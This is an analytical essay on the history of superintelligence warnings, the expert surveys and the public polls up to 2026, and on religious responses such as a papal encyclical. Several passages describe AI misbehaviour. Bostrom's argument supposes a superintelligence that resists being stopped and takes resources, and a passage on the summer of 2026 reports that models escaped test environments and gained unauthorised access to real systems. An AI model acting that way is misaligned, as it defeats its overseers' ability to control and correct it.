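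Lighthill also speculated that some men build robots to compensate for being unable to bear children. The Council printed his survey with replies from specialists as *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, noted in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (McCarthy) that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the subject.

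Lighthill was right that the general methods of his time broke down outside toy problems. The *Lighthill report* page on Kris Yotam's wiki records that he expected researchers to abandon his middle category, the core of AI, within 25 years. They did not, and the combinatorial explosion of possibilities turned out to be less of a barrier than he thought. In 2017 the program AlphaZero, given only the rules of chess, learned by playing against itself which few moves were worth considering.

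Dreyfus and Lighthill doubted that the machines would work. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, raised a moral objection in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions, and he was disturbed that some psychiatrists hoped to treat patients with such programs. He argued that we should not give computers certain tasks even if they can do them, because some decisions call for wisdom and compassion that come from living a human life.

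### The singularity and its mockers

In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge told a NASA conference that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this the singularity because our ability to predict the future breaks down at that point. A character in Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division* called it "the Rapture for nerds", and "rapture of the nerds" became a standard jibe. People mostly used the joke to express scorn, although the charge that such beliefs are a religion in disguise is older.

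Chalmers (2010) writes in *The Singularity* that superhuman machines were discussed mainly on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops outside the universities, and suggests that academics stayed away because the idea seemed so speculative. The predicted dates also hurt the idea's credibility. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by about 2030. In 1996 the self-taught writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, predicted that the singularity would come in 2021.

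Yudkowsky calculated his date from the doubling of computer speeds every two years. If computers as clever as people did the research, the next doubling would take two years, the following one a year, then six months, and so on. All the doublings together would take no more than four years. But a chip designer who thinks twice as fast still has to wait for a factory to make the chip. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete.

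David Chalmers, a philosopher respected for his work on consciousness, tried to make the argument for superhuman machines rigorous. A scornful account of one of his talks, published in Rationally Speaking (2009), objected that he refused to define "AI" or the two higher grades he called AI+ and AI++. His published paper defines all three. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than any human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Singularity* (2012) called the derision misplaced because the idea deserved serious study. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

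The forecasters answered the mockery in different ways. Vinge gave sceptics something to check by describing what we should see if he were wrong. For example, hardware would stop improving because nobody could automate the design of such complicated chips. Kurzweil devoted a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) to his critics, beginning with what he called the criticism from incredulity. He thought people misjudged the future because they expected progress to be steady when it was exponential. Halfway through the fifteen-year project to read the human genome, he said, scientists had finished about 1 percent, and critics laughed. But the amount was doubling every year, and seven doublings take 1 percent past 100 percent.

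Kurzweil's example shows how intuition can fail, but it does not show that intelligence will grow as DNA sequencing did. In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued that it would not. They wrote that faster hardware was not enough, because human-level software would first require a deep scientific understanding of the mind, and that this understanding becomes harder to gain as researchers learn more.

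Yudkowsky questioned whether absurdity was a good reason to disbelieve a prediction. In *Stranger Than History*, a 2007 blog post, he asked readers to imagine hearing several predictions in 1901. One was that nothing can travel faster than a certain speed, and that time itself changes to prevent it. Another was that billions of adding machines, each more powerful than all those of 1901 combined, would form a global network. He set these beside ridiculous predictions he had made up, such as a shade of paint that makes people fall upwards. Someone in 1901 could not have told the true predictions from the false ones by how they sounded.

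He thought people overlook this because we know how history turned out and forget how strange it would have seemed beforehand. So we expect a future much like the present, although the present would have astonished our great-grandparents.

The argument is good, but removing a bad reason for disbelief does not supply a reason to believe. Most forecasts that sound absurd are false, as the example of the invented paint illustrates. Yudkowsky accepted this, writing the same year that "reversed stupidity is not intelligence". The Singularity Institute, which he helped to found, later gave no date for the intelligence explosion. It also dismissed robot rebellions as science fiction, arguing that the danger was machines that would be indifferent to us and use resources we need to survive.

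### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took these ideas to a much wider public in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that staying switched on and acquiring resources would help a machine achieve almost any goal. A superintelligence whose goal was to make paperclips would therefore have reason to turn everything it could reach into paperclips and to resist anyone who tried to stop it.

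Ben Goertzel (2015), an AI developer, thought nearly all the main ideas in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had already appeared in Yudkowsky's writing, but that Bostrom had given them the rigour of a good analytic philosopher. Brundage (2015) called the book a "must-read".

Goertzel had also noticed people reacting differently to his work, which he linked to recent successes of AI programs built for particular tasks. They used to tell him "You're nuts" and that human-level machines might be possible in ten thousand years. By 2015 they were just as likely to ask whether Google had already built one, and then whether it would kill everybody. Peter Norvig of Google told him that the public's outrage had shifted quite suddenly from the failure of AI research to its possible success.

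Much of the alarm came from famous people outside the field. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* reports that Elon Musk wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and that Bill Gates said he could not understand people who saw no problem. At MIT in October 2014, Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and compared its makers to the man in stories who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will control the demon. That December, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Both expressed fear rather than a moral objection to the machine itself. Musk wanted regulators to oversee AI, and in 2015 he helped found OpenAI.

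Many AI researchers were scornful. According to The New Yorker, they found Bostrom's views implausible, or a distraction from more immediate benefits and moral problems, at a time when AI could barely guide a robot through a door. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, revived Asimov's phrase "Frankenstein complex". A Washington think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse.

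The best-known dismissal came in 2015 from Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, who said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He meant that the problem was too distant for anyone to do useful work on it. But Mars could only become crowded slowly and in plain view, whereas the philosopher Nick Bostrom was worried about a change that might be sudden. The computer scientist Stuart Russell instead compared the situation to moving humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

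Etzioni tried to settle what experts thought by surveying the 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 80 of whom replied. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" He reported the survey in MIT Technology Review in September 2016 under the title *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*.

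| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni combined the last two answers and concluded that 92.5 percent of respondents thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. One called Bostrom a "professional scare monger".

Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in November with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked whether superintelligence would be dangerous, and that Bostrom's argument depended only on how hard it would be to control, not on how soon it arrived. They were right about the survey. Somebody who expected superintelligence in thirty years and was terrified of it would have chosen "more than 25 years", and Etzioni would have counted that person as unworried.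 His figures better support nearly the opposite conclusion, since three quarters of the respondents expected superintelligence eventually.

Katja Grace and colleagues did ask about danger in a survey of 352 machine learning researchers that year. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would have an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. Most of these researchers therefore did not expect a catastrophe, but 5 percent is a high chance for an outcome that severe.

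### Which technical doubts did later systems overturn?

Machines can now often pass for human in a simpler version of Turing's game, with one partner instead of two. In 2024 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people who chatted with OpenAI's model GPT-4 for five minutes took it for a human 54 percent of the time. Turing's date was about 25 years too early, and he underestimated the storage required. He allowed a billion binary digits, but GPT-3, the model before GPT-4, needs nearly three thousand times as many.

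People also no longer believe that each machine must have one narrow purpose, since a single language model can translate, write programs and discuss a sonnet. Programs have proved new theorems, contrary to the claim that a machine can never do anything really new. Jefferson could still object that the model feels nothing when it discusses the sonnet, because his objection was about feeling rather than performance.

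Allen and Greaves were wrong to think that engineers would first have to understand the mind. Engineers trained large neural networks on huge amounts of text without knowing in detail how people think, or even how the finished networks work. Good had also expected that they would need to understand the brain better, but he guessed correctly in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably use "vast artificial neural circuitry". Chalmers had called software the main obstacle and hardware trends a poor guide. New algorithms mattered, but faster chips mattered more than he expected, because methods that had disappointed researchers in the 1980s worked far better on a much larger scale.

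These successes do not show that Bostrom was right about what a superintelligence would do, or that Good was right about an intelligence explosion. The forecasts have been weakest on dates. Good's date of 2000 and Yudkowsky's of 2021 both passed without a superintelligence, and the period Vinge named in 1993 runs until 2030.

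## What does the public make of warnings about superintelligence?

Before 2023, the people arguing about superintelligence were mostly researchers, philosophers and a few celebrities. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent modern neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no date, probability or proposed law, so people who disagreed about these could all sign it.

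Most Americans agreed with the warning when pollsters read it to them. In July 2023 YouGov polled registered voters for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation. Seventy percent endorsed a nearly identical sentence, and 76 percent thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports that the parties hardly differed: 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans saw such a threat. But when the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans that spring which of several dangers was most likely to cause extinction, only about 4 percent chose AI, and far more chose nuclear war or climate change.

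### A bestseller and a call for prohibition

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the warning bluntly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that engineers train AI systems rather than design them part by part, so they cannot choose the goals the systems end up with. Like Bostrom, they expect a superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals to take the resources people need. They want an international ban, enforced by monitoring advanced chips.

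The book became a New York Times bestseller. The Guardian's reviewer took its argument seriously, while New Scientist's reviewer told readers that AI was not going to kill them all. Ball says the book summarizes the pair's "terrified (and some say terrifying)" view. Even a bestseller reaches only a small part of the public, and there is no sign in the polls that this one changed many people's minds.

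The next month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers would proceed "safely and controllably", as well as "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names signers as far apart politically as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The safety condition addresses fear, while the requirement for public buy-in addresses the moral complaint that companies are taking this risk without asking anyone.

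The signers objected for different reasons. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the statement they had signed as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, said that superintelligence without safeguards could be "the ultimate expression of human hubris".

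The institute also released a poll of 2,000 American adults, taken between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Bryson Gillette reached people by text message and through an online panel, according to the firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Seventy-three percent wanted robust regulation, and 5 percent wanted development as quickly as possible.

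Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded from the 5 percent figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result. If 64 percent wanted to wait or stop and 5 percent wanted faster development, the other 31 percent gave neither answer, but Tegmark counted them all as opponents of a race.

The same poll suggests that few Americans regard superintelligence as fantasy. Forty-nine percent expected superhuman AI within five years, whereas none of the researchers in Etzioni's 2016 survey had expected it within ten years.

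### Jacob Coxon resigns

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In a second post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

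Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

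Evan Hubinger replied that "Jacob is correct here" and gave his estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade. He was talking about future systems. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he considered the risk from current models low, a qualification that many retellings dropped. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher, also saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to continue building AI.

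On 9 September the BBC programme Newsnight asked Geoffrey Hinton about the estimate. He called it "not unreasonable", and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, answered, "Wow. Oh my god." *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives a longer account of the interview. Hinton said that nobody knows how to estimate the probability, but that it would be silly to put it at only 1 percent. He had once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thought it might be ten years or less. The Chinese report also misattributes Hubinger's estimate to Coxon.

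Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, criticizes the number itself, pointing out that most people who hear "10%" from a head of alignment science will take it for an expert measurement. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold is right that the figure reflects how worried Hubinger is, not a measured frequency. But a listener who hears only that experts are "concerned" cannot tell whether they put the risk at one in ten or one in a million.

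Some commentators remained scornful. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus watched Coxon tell the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, calls such scenarios absurd fantasies that distract from harms AI is already causing. Marcus also defended Coxon against false stories about his career, and accepted that Coxon could testify to what people inside the companies think. Others saw the warnings as advertising, including Serazio (2026) in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*.

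### Why did an old warning spread so far?

Bostrom, Hawking and Hinton had all said similar things years before Coxon did. By 13 September, Coxon's thread on X had 169 million views. Paddo (2026) calculates in *I Agree With Jacob* that this was 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI had received. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so far fewer than 169 million people read the thread. Leike had led a safety team and was much more senior than Coxon, so Coxon's rank cannot explain the difference.

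Ball suggests that Coxon's posts may have been a final straw amid growing unease about AI. He also blames the industry's myth of its own genius and the long history of stories about intelligent machines. Those last two may explain why people were ready to believe Coxon, but both already existed in 2024.

The events of the summer explain the timing better. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Readers had therefore just seen in the news that a program could escape. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Employers usually dispute the account of someone who resigns in protest, but here serving colleagues and then the chief executive largely confirmed it, so journalists could report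 the warning without finding a second source for what insiders believed. We can only guess how much each of these conditions mattered in September.

### How many people are afraid?

Pollsters soon asked about the warnings. Public First, a London firm, questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73 percent concerned about a threat to human survival. Earlier polls, including those in YouGov (2025) and Jain (2026), suggest that this concern did not arise suddenly. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a survey for the magazine The Argument.

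| Poll | Date and sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute | July 2023, registered voters | Whether AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | 76% yes |
| YouGov | 27–30 June 2025, 1,112 adult citizens | Concern about AI "causing the end of the human race on earth" | 43% concerned (16% very, 27% somewhat) |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
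| Politico | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September 2026, adults nationwide | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% concerned (38% very, 35% somewhat) |

People's answers depend more on the wording of the question than on the year it was asked. About three quarters said that AI *could* threaten humanity in both 2023 and 2026, while about a quarter say that extinction is *likely* when asked that instead. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten can consistently say that AI could destroy us, that this is a concern, and that it is unlikely.

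YouGov's question is more useful for following a trend because the firm has repeated it. Concern stood at 46 percent in April 2023, fell to 37 percent by March 2025 and rose to 43 percent by June. When YouGov asked about the risk that "a technology" would end the human race, without naming one, 41 percent were concerned. Either most of those people were already thinking of AI, or part of the fear in all these polls is a general unease about technology that people apply to whichever example the pollster names.

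The public worries more about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting by itself. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but an even larger share worried about people using them to do it.

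### Too fast, but not "stop"

CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow the development of AI but not to stop it. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 percent said that AI was developing "too fast" (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Coxon's resignation had little to do with that figure. In February, 63 percent of the 5,119 adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center had already said the same (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), as had 71 percent in early May (YouGov, 2026).

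Quinnipiac has also asked repeatedly whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, with the same result. In April 2025, 44 percent expected more harm. In September 2026, 53 percent did, little changed from March. Opinion had therefore worsened before the alarm, which seems to have drawn attention to a worry people already had.

Support for a pause depends heavily on the other answers available. When Politico offered two answers, 48 percent said that AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause, while 31 percent wanted them to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four, only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent chose slowing down instead. The 18-point gap in support for a pause is much larger than Politico's stated margin of error of 2.2 points, which covers only random variation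 in who is sampled.

In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach to AI development over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The wording may have raised that share, since few people will say they are against being careful.

Sponsors can get large majorities in a similar way. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86 percent of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. It is hard to think of a reason to refuse one if it has no drawbacks. Quinnipiac also found 86 percent in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards, but its question added "even if it slows down AI development". Quinnipiac's result means more because supporters had to accept that development might slow.

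Readers' polls are the weakest evidence of public opinion. Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* reports that 46 percent of 1,787 readers wanted to stop AI development now and 30 percent wanted to delay it. Nine percent thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, and 5 percent thought the singularity would never come. The respondents had chosen to read about AI endangering human survival and then chosen to vote. If a quarter of readers wanted a stop but were three times as likely to vote as the rest, they would cast half the votes, and collecting more votes would not correct the bias.

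### Frightened people who use chatbots

People can agree that AI might end humanity without worrying about it much. In The Argument's survey, only 6 percent of voters put AI among their two most important issues. Of the 27 percent who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten did not choose AI. Jain's title says that these voters don't care. That may be true of some, but others may think that no politician can do anything about the risk, or may rank issues by what they expect an election to change, such as prices.

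People also tend to name worries other than superintelligence when they describe AI's risks in their own words. The Pew Research Center (2025) asked Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why, and they most often said that AI would weaken human skills and connections.

Meanwhile, AI use is growing. The share of American adults who used AI daily for personal purposes rose from 14 to 21 percent between April and November 2025, and the share who never used it fell from 51 to 38 percent, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). In a Yahoo/YouGov (2025) survey of 1,770 adults, conducted from 23 to 27 October 2025, 58 percent had tried a chatbot, and 85 percent of those had found chatbots helpful.

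People can use chatbots and still fear superintelligence without being inconsistent. Someone who gives up a chatbot loses a useful tool and does almost nothing to stop a company building a superintelligence. The chatbot they use for recipes is also not the machine they fear. Regular users do tend to view AI somewhat more favourably. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 51 percent of weekly users expected AI to affect society well and 27 percent badly, whereas more of the public as a whole expected bad effects than good. But the Gallup (2026) survey found that Americans had become less favourable towards AI after two years of growing more favourable, and that the change was greatest among young adults, so growing up with the technology does not reliably make people like it.

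### Britain and elsewhere

British opinion looks similar. In January 2025 YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI. Sixty percent favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans, and 87 percent wanted a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before releasing them. The sponsor had an interest in the answers, as the Future of Life Institute did in the United States.

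Americans were among the most worried about AI in the 25 countries Pew surveyed in 2025. About half of Americans and Italians said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, compared with only 16 percent of South Koreans. The question was about everyday AI, so the answers do not show that South Koreans are calm about superintelligence, but the gap between countries does make American polls a poor guide to world opinion.

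### Has fear replaced scorn?

Outright scorn is now a minority view among Americans, and may always have been. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 11 percent were not concerned at all about a threat to human survival. Some of them may expect superintelligence but trust people to control it, so even fewer may think the idea absurd. In 2023, before Coxon joined either company, three quarters of voters thought the danger possible. The scorn described in earlier decades came mostly from experts and journalists, and pollsters rarely asked the public.

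Suspicion is also less common than the newspaper columns suggest. About half the people in Politico's poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26 percent thought the leaders were marketing their products. But people can think the leaders are sincere without trusting them, and Quinnipiac found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

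A gap between the parties may be opening. In 2023 Republicans were, if anything, slightly more likely than Democrats to see a threat. In Politico's poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 percent of Trump's. Harris voters were also more likely to want a pause (58 percent to 44 percent). Trump had dismissed the warnings, which may have influenced his supporters.

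### Dangerous, or wrong?

Nearly all of these polls are about harm. The clearest attempt to measure moral objection is *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 2,519 American adults taken between 7 and 16 October 2025.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| "Regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to create artificial intelligence" | 26.5% | 49.5% |
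| "Humanity should not have the power to create artificial intelligence" | 28.9% | 46.2% |
| "Given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible to not create artificial intelligence" | 35.6% | 33.8% |

Roughly a quarter of Americans say that creating AI is wrong, while more than twice as many, 59.4 percent, agree that using it in science and technology will cross boundaries that should never be crossed. Many people apparently believe AI will cross such boundaries without concluding that creating it is wrong. Only 39.7 percent think AI will let people control nature in ways they shouldn't, which is consistent with the earlier point that the charge of interfering with nature doesn't apply well to AI.

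Eom and colleagues asked people to set aside how useful AI might be, but not to suppose that it is safe, so their question about benefits separates moral objection from fear less cleanly than it appears to. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone could agree that creating it is wrong whatever the benefits, but would change their mind if the danger went away. The survey also described AI with examples such as self-driving cars and music recommendations, so the answers are not about superintelligence.

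The Future of Life Institute's poll asked a better question about "expert-level" AI, a step below superhuman. Forty percent wanted a halt until it is proven controllable and safe, and 17 percent said that nobody should ever develop it. Such proof would satisfy the 40 percent. Some of the 17 percent object on principle, but others may believe that it will never arrive.

A pollster could try to separate objections about safety from other objections by asking people to suppose that independent scientists had shown a superintelligence to be safe, and then asking whether a company should be allowed to build it. Many respondents would probably reject the premise, as opponents of genetically modified food seem to do, particularly if they thought the assurance had come from the companies.

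## What do religious leaders and thinkers say about advanced AI?

Pollsters struggle to find out whether people think AI is dangerous or wrong, but religious writers usually give their reasons. The most detailed religious treatment of AI so far is *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV. Encyclicals are papal letters that set out Catholic teaching, often for people outside the Church as well. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the treatment of factory workers.

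### Babel and Jerusalem

In paragraphs 7 to 10 of the encyclical, Leo compares two building projects from the Bible, the tower of Babel and the wall of Jerusalem. The wall lay in ruins until Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court, organised its repair in the fifth century BC, with different families and trades each taking a section. *What the Pope's Encyclical Misses About Language* (Rosen, 2026) quotes a passage in which Leo stresses that the city was reborn "not through the initiative of one man" but through everyone's shared responsibility.

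Leo condemns the wish to dominate and the kind of project in which a few people decide for everybody. He calls this wish for power, together with a demand for uniformity, the "Babel syndrome". He cannot be condemning construction as such, because Nehemiah was a builder too, and a more successful one than the builders of Babel. In a passage reprinted in The Patriot Post's *The AI Encyclical and Our Choice to Make*, he writes that "the primary choice is not between a 'yes' or 'no' to technology". He also denies, in a line that Rosen quotes, that any one language, digital or not, could turn everything about a person into data.

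In paragraph 107, Leo calls for public debate about whose values companies align AI with. Solving the technical problem of alignment would only make this question more urgent, since an AI that reliably does what it is told would serve whoever owns it.

Leo accepts in paragraph 111 that innovation can be a way of taking part in God's work of creation, so he cannot also hold that inventors trespass on God's territory just by inventing. His objection to the AI companies therefore differs from most moral objections to cloning. Changing who controls a superintelligence might answer it, but proving the machine safe would not if one company still controlled it.

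Leo is less accommodating towards transhumanism. In paragraphs 115 to 121 he criticises the hope of engineering away human limits and defends the limits themselves. This part of the encyclical comes closest to the old charge of playing God. It resembles Michael Sandel's argument that a drive to mastery makes people less able to appreciate life as a gift. When Leo presented the encyclical, he also spoke warmly of engineers whose technologies could relieve "immense suffering", according to the Vatican's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). But every medicine pushes back some limit, which makes both his argument and Sandel's hard to apply. A person who wants to avoid dementia and a person who wants to live for 500 years might one day take the same drug, and a doctor could not use a general defence of limits to decide which of them to refuse.

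### An AI developer at the Vatican

Leo presented the encyclical in person on 25 May 2026. He said that AI "needs to be disarmed", meaning that people should free it from uses that make it an instrument of domination, exclusion and death. He had chosen the word "disarmed" to attract attention, and he compared disarming AI to the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament. He also told the audience not to fear AI and said the Church had no technical answers to offer.

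Another speaker was Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who, Angelus News notes, is not a believer. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), he said every leading AI company works under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He listed commercial survival, the race to stay at the forefront of research, geopolitics, and "the older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition". He therefore wanted critics outside those pressures who would tell the companies when they were failing.

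Olah admitted much of what Pope Leo's critics later denied. But a company can listen to critics without doing what they ask, and appearing beside the pope is also good publicity. The Catholic writer Matthew Walther questioned how the joint appearance looked.

In the National Catholic Register's *'A Hopeful Document'*, several Catholics who work on AI praised Pope Leo's encyclical for applying established Catholic principles such as subsidiarity, the rule that people should make decisions at the most local level able to handle them. Vice President JD Vance called the encyclical "very profound".

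Other members and allies of the American government disliked it. *‘The Grand Humbling’*, published in Letters from Leo, a newsletter by an admirer of the pope, collects their replies. Doug Burgum, the Secretary of the Interior, said he hadn't known that commenting on technology was part of a pope's job. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, warned that governments given sweeping powers over AI in the name of safety would end up using them for surveillance. The newsletter points out that Sacks invests in technology companies, but his warning is worth considering regardless.

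ITIF's *AI Is Not Another Tower of Babel* (2026) is the most direct reply to Leo's argument. ITIF, the think tank that once gave its Luddite Award to people alarmed about AI, calls AI a tool that, like a hammer, can build a house or serve as a weapon. It accuses Leo of treating AI and its builders as morally suspect because he denies that technology is neutral. It adds that AI companies already answer to courts, customers and competitors, and that Leo says too little about how to get useful AI to the people who need it.

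The last complaint is reasonable, since people can die when a medical tool is delayed, but the hammer is a poor comparison. Leo claims that a technology takes on the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it, which doesn't require it to have a will of its own. A hammer's manufacturer has no say in what a carpenter builds, whereas the makers of a chatbot decide in advance how it will answer questions about abortion or war, and hundreds of millions of people then hear those answers.

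Jacobin's *The Human Soul of the Fight to Control AI* (2026) reports that critics have disputed what Leo says about just war and machine sentience but left his account of the politics of AI "almost entirely unchallenged". Sacks and ITIF did challenge that account, arguing that governments are the greater danger or that markets already keep AI companies in check.

### Other readings of Babel

Walther thought Leo had been too mild. In his view, quoted in The Week's *AI*, the lesson of Babel is "Don't build it!", rather than that the builders should have consulted more widely, and AI is "unambiguously evil". This is a fully moral objection, because neither better engineering nor better government would answer it. Genesis partly supports Walther, since God stops the work and never proposes a better tower. But God also scatters people who wanted to stay together in one city, and few readers take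 the story to mean that cities are evil.

Jewish interpreters have found further faults in the builders of Babel. *The Pope Found Babel in AI. Here's What Rabbis Saw* (Polonetsky and Tene, 2026) retells a rabbinic story in which the tower is so tall that a brick takes a year to reach the top. The builders sit down and weep when a brick falls, but nobody stops when a worker falls to his death. Polonetsky and Tene apply this to companies that treat the people they replace as costs to remove. They also follow Rabbi Jonathan Sacks, who read the Babel story as a criticism of empire. In his reading, God scatters the builders to restore the variety he had always wanted.

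They want laws and democratic institutions to control AI, but are wary of a single set of rules for the whole world, which Leo's supporters might not expect. They cite an ancient Jewish rule that a defendant in a capital case went free if every judge voted to convict, because judges who all agreed had presumably stopped thinking. This is a good reason to let countries try different rules on schools or employment, but a weaker one for a machine that could kill people everywhere, because the most careless country would set the risk for all the others.

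Rosen, who has written about AI and Jewish sources, disagrees with Leo about language. He calls language models "the anti-Babel" because they help people understand each other by translating between languages instead of imposing one. He admits that chatbots tend to write alike and that technology threatens some small languages. His comparison also has a problem with the Genesis story itself, in which the builders can attempt the tower because they all understand one another, and God confuses their speech to prevent whatever they might do next. A machine that lets everybody understand everybody would put people back in the builders' original situation. Most of us would welcome that, although it means disagreeing with God's decision in the story.

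### May people create?

Leo's idea that inventors can share in God's work has a long history. The Lutheran theologian Philip Hefner gave it an influential form in *The Human Factor* (1993), where he called human beings "created co-creators". He meant that they depend on God and on the natural world that produced them, but that God also made them free to help bring about something new. Hefner thought they should use this freedom to make the future most wholesome for that natural world.

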